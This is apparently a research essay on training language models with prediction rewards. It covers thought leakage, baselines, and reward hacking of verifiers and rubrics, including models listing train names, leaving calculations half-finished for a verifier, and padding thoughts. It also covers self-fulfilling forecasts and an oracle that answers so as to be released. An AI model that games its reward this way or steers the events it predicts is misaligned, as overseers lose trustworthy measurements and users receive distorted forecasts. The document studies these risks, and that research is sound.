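A real leak requires a writer that already has the answer. It can cut the loss on the A/B example from 0.673 to zero by writing down the next token, which teaches the model nothing about prediction. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) addresses a closely related problem in training one model, the refiner, to rewrite questions so that a second model answers them correctly. A refiner that can solve a question could put the answer into the rewritten version. To discourage this, a judge model measures the perplexity of the right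 answer before and after the rewriting, and the training penalizes the refiner if the perplexity drops too far.

NOVER rewards the same kind of drop in perplexity that this method penalises. Developers can't tell from the drop alone whether a thought explains the answer or leaks it, because both make the answer more probable. They have to prevent leaks by controlling what information the model has when it writes the thought.

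### A baseline that cancels out

RLP compares each prediction with one that a slowly updated copy of the model makes without writing thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say they made the copy lag behind the model partly to reduce reward hacking, but their equations don't support this.

Let s be the log probability of the real token after a given thought, and b the log probability from the copy. The reward is s − b. With G thoughts at one position, the weight that training gives to a thought is:

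weight = G/(G − 1) × [(s − b) − average of (s − b)] = G/(G − 1) × (s − average s)

Because b is the same for all the thoughts, it doesn't affect their weights. The four harmful thoughts in RLP's example get weights of −0.33, −0.07, 0.07 and 0.33. If the copy's log probability were lower by 1, all four rewards would be positive and the thoughts would look helpful, but the weights would not change.

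Subtracting the same number from the reward for every possible thought leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all the thoughts add up to 1 and so can't all rise together. This holds even without comparing thoughts in groups. With one thought per position, subtracting such a number, called a baseline, still makes the updates less noisy. Zelikman and colleagues tried that version and found it a strong alternative, though comparing several thoughts did better by about 0.5 points on school maths and 3 points on common sense.

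As the copy catches up, a spurious gain fades from the reported reward, but not from the weights that thoughts get in training. The RLP appendix nevertheless counts this fading as a protection that the copy provides. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative weight only if it does worse than the other thoughts, but the appendix also credits the copy with this protection, saying that the weight is negative because the model falls behind the copy.

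Hatamizadeh and colleagues report one measurement, in which they varied how much of its old weights the copy keeps at each step, from 99% to 99.95%. The overall score ranged from 38.82 to 39.54 and was highest at their usual setting of 99.9%, which they interpret as a clear peak. By their equations the setting should make no difference, so either the code departs from the equations or the spread of 0.72 points is noise between runs. If it is noise, RLP's lead of about 5 points over continued pretraining is still too large to explain that way, but the difference between 16 thoughts (42.17) and 32 thoughts (41.75) may also be noise.

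The cancellation also removes a possible exploit. If the comparison with the copy affected training, a model could increase its reward by getting worse at predicting without generating a thought first, since the copy would slowly get worse too. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reply that the model would lose reward at once because it would have to get worse before the copy did, but a model could get worse without thoughts while staying good with them. Training still wouldn't favor this exploit, because lowering the copy's score, b, raises the reward of every thought equally. The exploit would only mislead developers who judge progress by the reported reward.

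Some methods reward the percentage by which a thought lowers perplexity, which means dividing by the perplexity without a thought. *NOVER* similarly proves that if training then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, the result is the same as with plain perplexity. It therefore leaves out the comparison with the no-thought perplexity.

A baseline does matter when a method cuts off or rounds the reward before averaging. RLPR sets rewards below the baseline to zero, so four thoughts scoring below it would all get zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. If the baseline dropped below all four scores, training would favour the best thought. VR-CLI's stepped rewards for story plans also depend on the baseline, but a frozen model computes it, so the model being trained can't change it.

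### When the scoring model is the weak point

Even with a fixed target and no leak, some model has to compute the target's probability. NOVER uses a proxy, which is a copy of the model being trained, to measure the perplexity of the reference answer after each thought. *NOVER* calls the failure of simpler versions the "curse of proxy".

The full method adds up three rewards, each worth at most 1, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, for the thought's rank by perplexity, and for efficiency. Training failed without the efficiency reward. Some models wrote longer and longer responses that became garbled and broke the format. Others almost stopped thinking and wrote little more than a keyword naming the question's academic field.

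The keyword may improve the prediction a little, at almost no risk, because knowing that a question is about chemistry helps the proxy predict the vocabulary of the answer. It doesn't improve the reasoning. This resembles the way thoughts became shorter on long answers in Meta's experiments.

NOVER's length correction is a likely cause of the garbled responses because it favours longer thoughts, although the paper attributes them to a mismatch between the proxy and the changing model. Suppose the loss on the answer is 2 nats per token after a 10-token thought. A 1,000-token thought gets the same corrected perplexity with a loss of 4.8 nats per token, which makes each token of the answer about 16 times less probable. Padding the thought to 1,000 tokens therefore improves the corrected perplexity if it raises the loss by less than 2.8 nats per token.

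Three changes stopped the failures, but only together:

- Every 100 steps, the proxy's weights moved a tenth of the way towards the model's. This helped a lot, but responses still sometimes grew out of control.
- A response with a broken format earned nothing at all, however good its perplexity.
- The efficiency reward, NOVER's bonus for short and helpful thoughts, made padding less worthwhile.

With the second and third changes but not the first, the models recovered from each breakdown and then broke down again. With all three, training was stable, and NOVER reports a run of more than 200,000 steps without either failure. (Ordinary runs lasted at most 5,000.)

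These experiments show that training broke down, but they are weaker evidence of reward hacking, because garbled text can also come from unstable training. NOVER tracked the failures by response length. To show hacking, it would also have to show that the reward kept rising while the answers got worse.

NOVER's reward also ignores the answer that the model itself writes, a gap that its experiments don't examine. The reward depends only on the thought, the format and the probability of the reference answer, but training still makes the model's own answer more or less likely along with the thought before it. A response with good reasoning and a bad final answer can therefore earn full reward. This problem should correct itself if answers usually follow from the reasoning, but the reward doesn't require them to.

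It is unclear whether the scoring model should stay fixed. NOVER argues that a frozen scorer becomes less well matched to the model being trained as that model changes. But thoughts written for a frozen scorer, such as BOW's judge, have to make sense to a model that training hasn't changed. If the scorer changes along with the model writing the thoughts, the two can develop conventions that no one else understands. In general, reasoning may not stay readable when training rewards only its usefulness.

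### Rewards from the model's own confidence

A reward based on the model's confidence in its own answer has no outside target. Suppose a model answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and its reward is the probability it gave to the answer it wrote. The average reward is 0.52. X gets 0.6, which is 0.08 above the average, and Y gets 0.4, which is 0.12 below it, so training makes X more likely and Y less likely. Each step widens the gap until the model always answers X, even if Y is correct.

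A prediction reward based on the reference answer rises only when the model gives that answer more probability, and it falls when the model grows more confident in a different answer. Hatamizadeh and colleagues correctly use this point to defend RLP against the charge that it merely rewards confidence. They contrast RLP with a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that uses the model's confidence as the reward.

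The calculation shows what behaviour such rewards lead to if training continues long enough, but not how quickly. In the earlier experiment with a bonus for predictable responses, the responses became long and repetitive, which fits the same pattern. A mixed reward may take longer to exploit. One alternative that Dong and colleagues tried gave 1 for a correct next token and, for a wrong one, the probability the model had assigned to it. Under this rule, a model that is 99% sure of everything would earn at least 0.99 every time, even if every prediction was wrong. Yet Dong and colleagues found that the rule generally worked about as well as exact matching, so in a short run a model may exploit an obvious flaw only a little or not at all.

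### How other rewards fail

Experiments have documented the hacking of other automatic rewards much more thoroughly than the hacking of prediction rewards. Some of it exploits answer checkers that are correct but too narrow. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for those trains. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

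OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were all trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used this trick, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which weren't trained that way, never did. The models used the trick 40 times on the ten easier levels and 458 times on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with different checkers. The model trained with the original checker learned the trick. The second checker also renamed the trains before testing the rule, so a list of names failed, and the model trained with it didn't learn the trick.

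The trick works because the labels are in the prompt, so the model can copy what it is supposed to predict. A thought that leaks the target creates the same problem. Scoring the rule on trains the model hasn't seen would also prevent the trick, and a prediction reward does something similar by hiding the continuation.

Even when the answer is hidden, a model can still find it by luck or by a lazy method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for the final answer encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, because a guess that passes gets the same reward as a derivation. The same should be true of likelihood rewards. If a model guesses 90 cups of birdseed in its thought and then confirms the guess, the reference answer becomes as probable as it would after a proper calculation.

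A model can also learn to mislead a learned verifier, because the model writes the text that the verifier checks. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based checkers for maths answers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of the right ones, often because of the format. They then had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined reward averaged 57.3% on maths tests, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

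Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small verifier to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. But the model trained with it peaked at only 55.6%. Some fine-tuned verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to hack in training. Verifiers that write out their reasoning accepted wrong answers containing empty characters or garbled text. A verifier that gives its verdict directly was more robust, and a training run that used it showed no hacking.

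A likelihood reward should resist this kind of attack better. Garbled text that makes a verifier accept a wrong answer can work on every question, because nothing limits how many answers the verifier accepts. Under a likelihood reward, no thought can make every answer probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Text that raises the probability of the answer 90 lowers the probability of something else, and the model can't see which answer the reward will use. NOVER's length correction weakens this protection, because a longer thought improves the corrected score whatever the answer is.

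The best measurements of how hacking grows during training come from rubrics, lists of criteria that a response should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with another language model checking each criterion. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the checker a panel of three stronger models unanimously judged unmet.

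With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini to about the same extent. The two checkers made similar mistakes, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely discussed the right topic.

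Part of the problem remained even with a better checker. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they compared responses without it. The responses had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics gave too little weight to those losses.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the model's own log probabilities to monitor training. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap narrowed as training improved the model, and its size closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak checker, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving, while the training reward kept rising. The gap was a useful warning partly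 because the model wasn't being trained to reduce it.

*NOVER* comes closest to directly comparing a prediction reward with learned verifiers. It used different rewards to train Qwen2.5 base models on 2,000 questions from many subjects, and measured the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.3 | 33.5 |
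| Trained verifier | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Language-model judge, lenient | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Language-model judge, strict | training failed | 21.6 |
| NOVER | 28.1 | 36.6 |

The lenient judge rewarded vague answers that sounded right. To exploit the trained verifier, the model wrote only the first steps of a calculation, followed by a prompt to finish it. The verifier then solved the problem itself and marked the answer correct. Neither trick works on NOVER's reward, which is computed without the model's answer.

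But this isn't a comparison under equal optimisation. NOVER needed an efficiency reward, a synchronised proxy and a strict format rule to train stably, and no comparable effort went into the verifiers. None of the studies described here trains the same model equally hard against a well-tuned verifier and a well-tuned prediction reward while measuring how much each is exploited. VeriFree did slightly better than a trained verifier with one model and about as well with another, but those results compare only final accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues' method would suit the missing experiment. As training goes on, independent judges could read the thoughts that newly make a reference answer probable and count how many contain no sound reason for it.

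## When a prediction can change what it predicts

Researchers have begun to reward models for forecasting real events, such as elections, court rulings and company results, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its pretraining ended. But if the event hasn't happened yet, a forecast may prompt people to change the outcome.

### Learning from real events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the model was given news headlines from before a random date in the betting period, then reasoned and stated a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A second round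 added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

They tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower is better in both columns, and always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
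| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the starting model and the market. The best model trained on only the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. Adding the generated questions and combining seven forecasts lowered that to 0.190.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) switched to the log score and a larger model, Qwen3-32B. A program wrote 5,120 training questions from news articles, and another language model with access to later news determined the answers. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large, had a Brier score of 0.211.

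The starting model's log loss on those questions was 0.721, worse than the 0.693 it would have had by always answering 50%. Much of what it learned was probably to be less confident. If its calibration error was about the same at every level of confidence, miscalibration contributed the square of that error to its Brier score, or 0.047 before training and 0.011 after. That drop is about half of the total improvement in its Brier score.

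Two other projects changed when the reward is given. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on questions that are still open and rewards them once the answer is known. The agents' forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight consecutive days of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) has an agent forecast the same event on several dates and adds up the scores.

### A proper score with an improper update

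A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if training uses the score unchanged. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The table shows the weight training gives the 100% forecast.

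| Outcome | Chance | Weight without dividing | Weight after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.1 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Training favours the honest forecast without the division, because the rare large loss from overconfidence outweighs the frequent small gains. Once the division is applied, all that matters is which of the two forecasts scores higher, and the overconfident one does so nine times out of ten.

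The 2025 experiments fit this calculation. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those two tenths. One model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extremes as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. The choice of score matters even without the division. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that all proper scores have the same optimum, but a model trained on a limited number of questions can learn different things from different scores. A single outcome is also weak evidence about the reasoning behind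 a forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based on single outcomes can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened.

### How the future leaks into the past

Web text can be in a model's pretraining data long before anyone uses it for a reward, whereas no earlier text contains the result of a later event. But waiting for events is slow, so most projects train on questions that have already been answered and hide everything published after the forecast date. The answer can still get through in several ways:

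- A newer base model may have read about the event in pretraining.
- A search tool may give an article the wrong date. Turtel and colleagues had o3, another OpenAI model, look for headlines that revealed too much, and removed the affected questions from their test.
- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose somebody collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign before the end of the year. It can be in the collection only if the minister has already resigned.
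- A second pass over the same questions lets the model learn the answers themselves. The 2025 experiments therefore used each question only once.

The 2025 test set contained only questions scheduled to close before its collection date, which prevents the problem with the minister. The training questions didn't get the same checks. Leaks matter more in training than in a test, where they only inflate one score, because training rewards the model for exploiting them. For example, the model could learn that questions with distant deadlines usually resolve to yes.

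*FutureWorld* avoids these leaks because its questions have no answers yet when the agents forecast. But those are also the only questions whose answers a forecast could affect. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues describe outcomes as independent of the model, which is true of events that were over before training began. They did not test what happens when people use the forecasts.

### Two forecasts that are both right

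A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts by being published or used. The theory of proper scoring rules excludes such predictions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is 50%, some of them get nervous, and the chance of a run is in fact 50%. If the forecast is 99%, nearly all of them hurry to the bank, and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. Their expected log losses are:

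forecast of 0.50: −ln 0.50 = 0.693

forecast of 0.99: −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056

A model that minimises its expected loss will publish the forecast that ruins the bank. A forecast of 1% would score equally well if it were also self-consistent, because log loss depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on whether the outcome is good.

A model can't change the entropy of fixed text, so it can lower its expected loss only by reducing the divergence. Here both forecasts have zero divergence, so their expected losses differ only in entropy. A forecaster that can influence what it predicts can lower its loss by making the outcome more predictable.

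### When the best score requires a wrong forecast

One might hope that the best-scoring forecast is at least correct after publication. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that it generally isn't. In their own bank example, a published forecast of p leads to this chance of a run:

chance of a run = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

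The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Applying log loss to their formula gives the following results.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.302 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.252 |

The forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 97%, although the chance of a run is then only 94%. For any given chance of a run, the loss curve is flat around the honest forecast, so a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the loss. Raising the forecast from 90% to 91% adds about 0.0001 nats of divergence, but it also frightens a few more depositors, which makes a run more certain and removes about 0.014 nats of entropy.

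The same reasoning applies to any strictly proper score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for each such score, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect the world, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it expresses complete certainty. In simulations with five possible outcomes, where the forecast's influence on those outcomes was chosen at random, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

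A different scoring rule can fix this for yes-or-no questions, but only by penalizing errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposed scoring rules that remove this incentive in a setting with audits.

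### Oracles and the Predict-O-Matic

People worried about very capable AI were discussing this problem before language models became widespread. One old safety proposal is an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) object that answers affect the world too. They deliberately assume a worst case in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. It follows from these assumptions that the oracle will give that answer, but the argument doesn't show how likely such an oracle is. Its purpose is to find designs that would be safe even in that case.

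Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019, according to LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*) is about a machine whose makers want only accurate predictions. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and they rise. A system selected for accuracy could therefore come to steer events even if nobody gave it that goal and it isn't trying to escape.

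A machine could make self-fulfilling predictions without knowing that it exists. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes two hypothetical predictors that have no knowledge of themselves but learn of each other's predictions. Each adjusts to the other, and they could move step by step to a self-consistent pair of forecasts.

### Why ordinary pretraining doesn't reward influence

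These arguments show which forecasts would score best, but a training method may never find them. Pretraining avoids this problem because the text is already fixed. The same kind of training would offer some protection even if predictions did affect events, because it treats the outcome as given and moves the prediction towards it.

A commenter on *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* describes a model that predicts the EU will pass "potato laws" when the actual text is "corn laws". Training makes "corn" more probable. It doesn't compare the result with what would have happened if the model had predicted something else, so it doesn't reward a prediction for making later ones easier.

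In the bank example with three self-consistent forecasts, a model trained this way on the results of its own published forecasts would end up at 90% if it started a little above 60%, and at 10% if it started below 60%. Just above 60%, runs would happen slightly more often than the model predicted, so training would raise its forecast. It would not settle at 97%, because runs would then happen only 94% of the time and training would lower the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind reach self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, and that which one they reach depends on the starting point rather than the score.

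Trial and error instead compares the rewards for forecasts slightly above and below 90%. Those rewards include each forecast's effect on depositors, so trial and error would push the forecast up to 97%.

Drift can do harm even when the model has no incentive to influence events. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Steven Byrnes imagines people secretly watching a model predict stock prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Predictions of a rise therefore come true more often than predictions of a fall, and the model gradually stops predicting falls.

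Byrnes is less confident that gradient descent rules out manipulation in a more capable system. In the earlier post on manipulative predictions, he suggests that such a system might work out the consequences of its answer while looking for context, then reject a correct answer because it would lead to something improbable. Training wouldn't reward this mistake, but it might not remove it completely. A predictor that had acquired its own goals could also try to influence events without being rewarded for it.

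### An experiment with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how much the training method matters. It calls an incentive hidden if a model could improve its performance by influencing the data but doesn't learn to do so.

In the simplest test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, an honest model's total squared error averages 2 per round, while a manipulative model's averages just over 1.25.

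With ordinary gradient descent, the models learned the honest prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to manipulate the first number. The loss function hadn't changed, but copies that happened to predict above 0.5 got easier data and survived the selection.

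In a second test, a reinforcement learner could gain half a point in any round by defecting, but it would then lose a full point in the next round. Its algorithm counted only the current reward, so it should always have defected. With population-based training, it often cooperated instead. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without a population. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that were already benefiting from earlier cooperation.

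The researchers also simulated a news site where showing an article increases readers' interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the articles they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. It caused larger changes than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak models can't exploit this incentive.

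Krueger and colleagues designed these worlds to reward influence and used tiny models, so the experiments don't show how often real systems behave this way. But they do show that a developer can't tell from the loss function alone whether a model has an incentive to influence what it predicts. A company that tests several versions of a forecasting model on the public and keeps the most accurate is selecting models in a similar way, even if it trained each version on fixed text.

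The proposed remedy was to rotate the models among several copies of the environment, so that a model that made the data easier to predict would mostly help the other models. This nearly eliminated the manipulation in the two simple tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

### What would give a language model this incentive

Several common or plausible changes to training would weaken the protection that fixed text provides:

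- Developers may train on text that the model, or an earlier version of it, wrote or influenced. The predictions then help determine the data, and the model can drift as in the stock example.
- The model's answers may determine what it reads next. Byrnes imagines asking a model for a promising solar cell material and then training it on articles about whichever material it names.
- The reward may cover several steps, so that one prediction gets credit for making later ones easier. *AlphaBet* adds up scores over several dates, but it trains on resolved questions, where a forecast can't change the event.
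- Developers may keep updating the model while people act on its forecasts.

Reinforcement learning on live forecasts can combine the last two, depending on how the model is updated. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 method compares four forecasts of the same event and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Suppose a model using this method makes two forecasts about the bank, 50% and 99%, and the newspaper publishes one of them at random. The average chance of a run is then 74.5%. At that chance, the expected log loss is 0.693 for the 50% forecast and 1.182 for the 99% forecast, so training favours 50%.

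If the model instead made one forecast per event, and training compared its reward with rewards from other events, the 99% forecast would score better, with an expected loss of 0.056 against 0.693. Comparing forecasts of the same event removes most of the benefit of making that event predictable, because all the forecasts share it. The same cancellation made RLP's baseline irrelevant. Here it is only a partial safeguard, because the published forecast still affects the outcome.

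### The attraction of dull data

A model that can choose what to predict can make its task easier by choosing text with low entropy, without changing the world. If Byrnes's solar cell model were rewarded for low loss on everything it read, it would do best to name a material with short, repetitive articles, whether or not the material made good solar cells.

This could easily outweigh the incentive to learn. By the earlier estimate, even perfect predictions would lower DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss of 0.334 nats per byte by only 0.017. Switching to a page that repeats one sentence would eliminate nearly all of the loss and teach the model nothing. A forecaster that picks its own questions has the same incentive to pick easy ones.

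Rewarding high loss instead would lead the model to choose random digits, which are unpredictable but contain nothing to learn. A better reward is the model's improvement over a fixed reference model on the same text. Random digits and repeated sentences then both get a reward of about zero, because the reference model predicts them as well as any model can. Unlike RLP's baseline, the reference model's loss doesn't cancel out, because it differs from one choice of text to the next. The remaining weakness is that a model could look for passages that it has memorised and the reference model hasn't.

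### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal is to score an oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads. With a small probability, their system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the event and computes the reward automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

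They demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but it was still wrong when people did.

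The method can't avoid that error, and how much it matters depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to buy shares wants to know the actual profit, but a health ministry asking about an epidemic wants to know what would happen without a warning, so that it can try to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of risks in general.

The method also needs many questions. If the system hides 1% of the answers, 1,000 questions yield about ten rewards, and nobody can use those ten answers. A program must be able to score the answers, and the hidden ones must not influence anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

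An easier option is to ask for the same counterfactual without actually hiding anything. In the design from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the hiding happens only inside the model the system uses for planning. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking for a forecast of what would happen if people ignored the forecast.

Neither version allows its answers to be checked the way Armstrong and O'Rourke's system does. Their system hides answers at random, so the hidden cases are a fair sample of what happens without a forecast, like the control group in a medical trial. If people read every forecast, nobody observes what happens without one, so no reward can correct a model that gets this wrong. The condition may also mislead the model, since people who ignore a reliable forecaster may be unusual in other ways.

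The second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke limits the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to do anything, but it doesn't stop self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list contains the names of companies, naming one may be enough to raise its share price.

With the forecasting models trained so far, developers can take the simpler precaution of training only on events that were over before the model forecast them, and not updating the model while people use its forecasts. If developers later want to train on events that those forecasts may have influenced, Byrnes suggests including the published forecast in the model's input. The model can then learn, for example, that a stock rose because people read the forecast and bought it.

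## Does accurate prediction require a model of the world?

Advocates of prediction rewards also think a model can't keep improving its predictions without a world model, an internal representation of the things the text describes and how they change.

### From predicting text to modelling its causes

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of this view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. Patel had asked whether a model that learns to imitate people could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight would do, and that even if no such person exists, the model could extrapolate from what it has learned about ordinary people.

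The argument has four steps:

1. Processes in the world produce text. For example, a chess commentary follows a game.
2. The state of those processes affects what comes next. The word after "White captures the" depends on the position on the board.
3. A model that ignores the state therefore has a higher loss than a model that works it out from the text so far.
4. Training lowers the loss, so with enough data and a large enough model it eventually produces a representation of the state.

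Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues develop the argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a series of posts on the safety of such models. They compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show. The "camera" is everything between an event and the training data, including the people who write about the event and the programs that collect and filter web pages. A good predictor has to model both the world and the camera. They think a large model is unlikely to simulate only the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

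But Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to simulate the writer's immediate environment in detail and distant things only roughly, because learning more about the world has diminishing returns. Suppose a fact raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9 whenever it matters, which lowers the loss on that token by 2.2 nats. If the fact matters once in 100 tokens, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.022 nats. If it matters once in ten million, the gain is 100,000 times smaller, and almost anything else the model could learn would lower the loss more.

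The camera also limits what a model can learn from the loss. In an example from earlier work, a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the security camera, so the picture still shows the diamond. A model that predicts the picture can make the same predictions for the theft as for an undisturbed vault without increasing its loss.

### Different states can share a next token

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple machine to show that optimal prediction requires more than getting the next token right. The machine writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next, but can work out the probability of each, and these probabilities are the reader's belief state.

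| Digits seen so far | What comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | If it is 0, the digit after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the three, equally likely | 0.5 | 1, with probability 2/3 |
| 01 | The random digit | 0.5 | Certainly 0 |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0.5 | Certainly 1 |

The best prediction for the next digit is the same in all three rows. But a reader who remembered only that prediction would be unable to tell "010", which 0 always follows, from "100", which 1 always follows. An optimal predictor may treat two histories as the same state only if

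P(future | history A) = P(future | history B) for every possible future, however long.

In this example, the loss shows how much of the state a predictor uses. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693 nats per digit. The best predictor that uses only the last digit gets 0.637. A predictor that has inferred its place in the cycle gets 0.231, because only one digit in three is random. A model with a loss of 0.25 must be tracking the cycle in some form.

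A recurrent network carries only an internal state from one token to the next, so to predict optimally it must keep such histories apart in that state. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it could put off distinguishing the histories until later. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the extension to transformers as a hypothesis and test it.

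Real models are also not optimal, and a model can make small errors in prediction while being badly wrong about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that always identifies exactly the legal next tokens has recovered the rules of a world with finitely many states. It then shows that a model that is only nearly right about those tokens can be far from recovering the rules.

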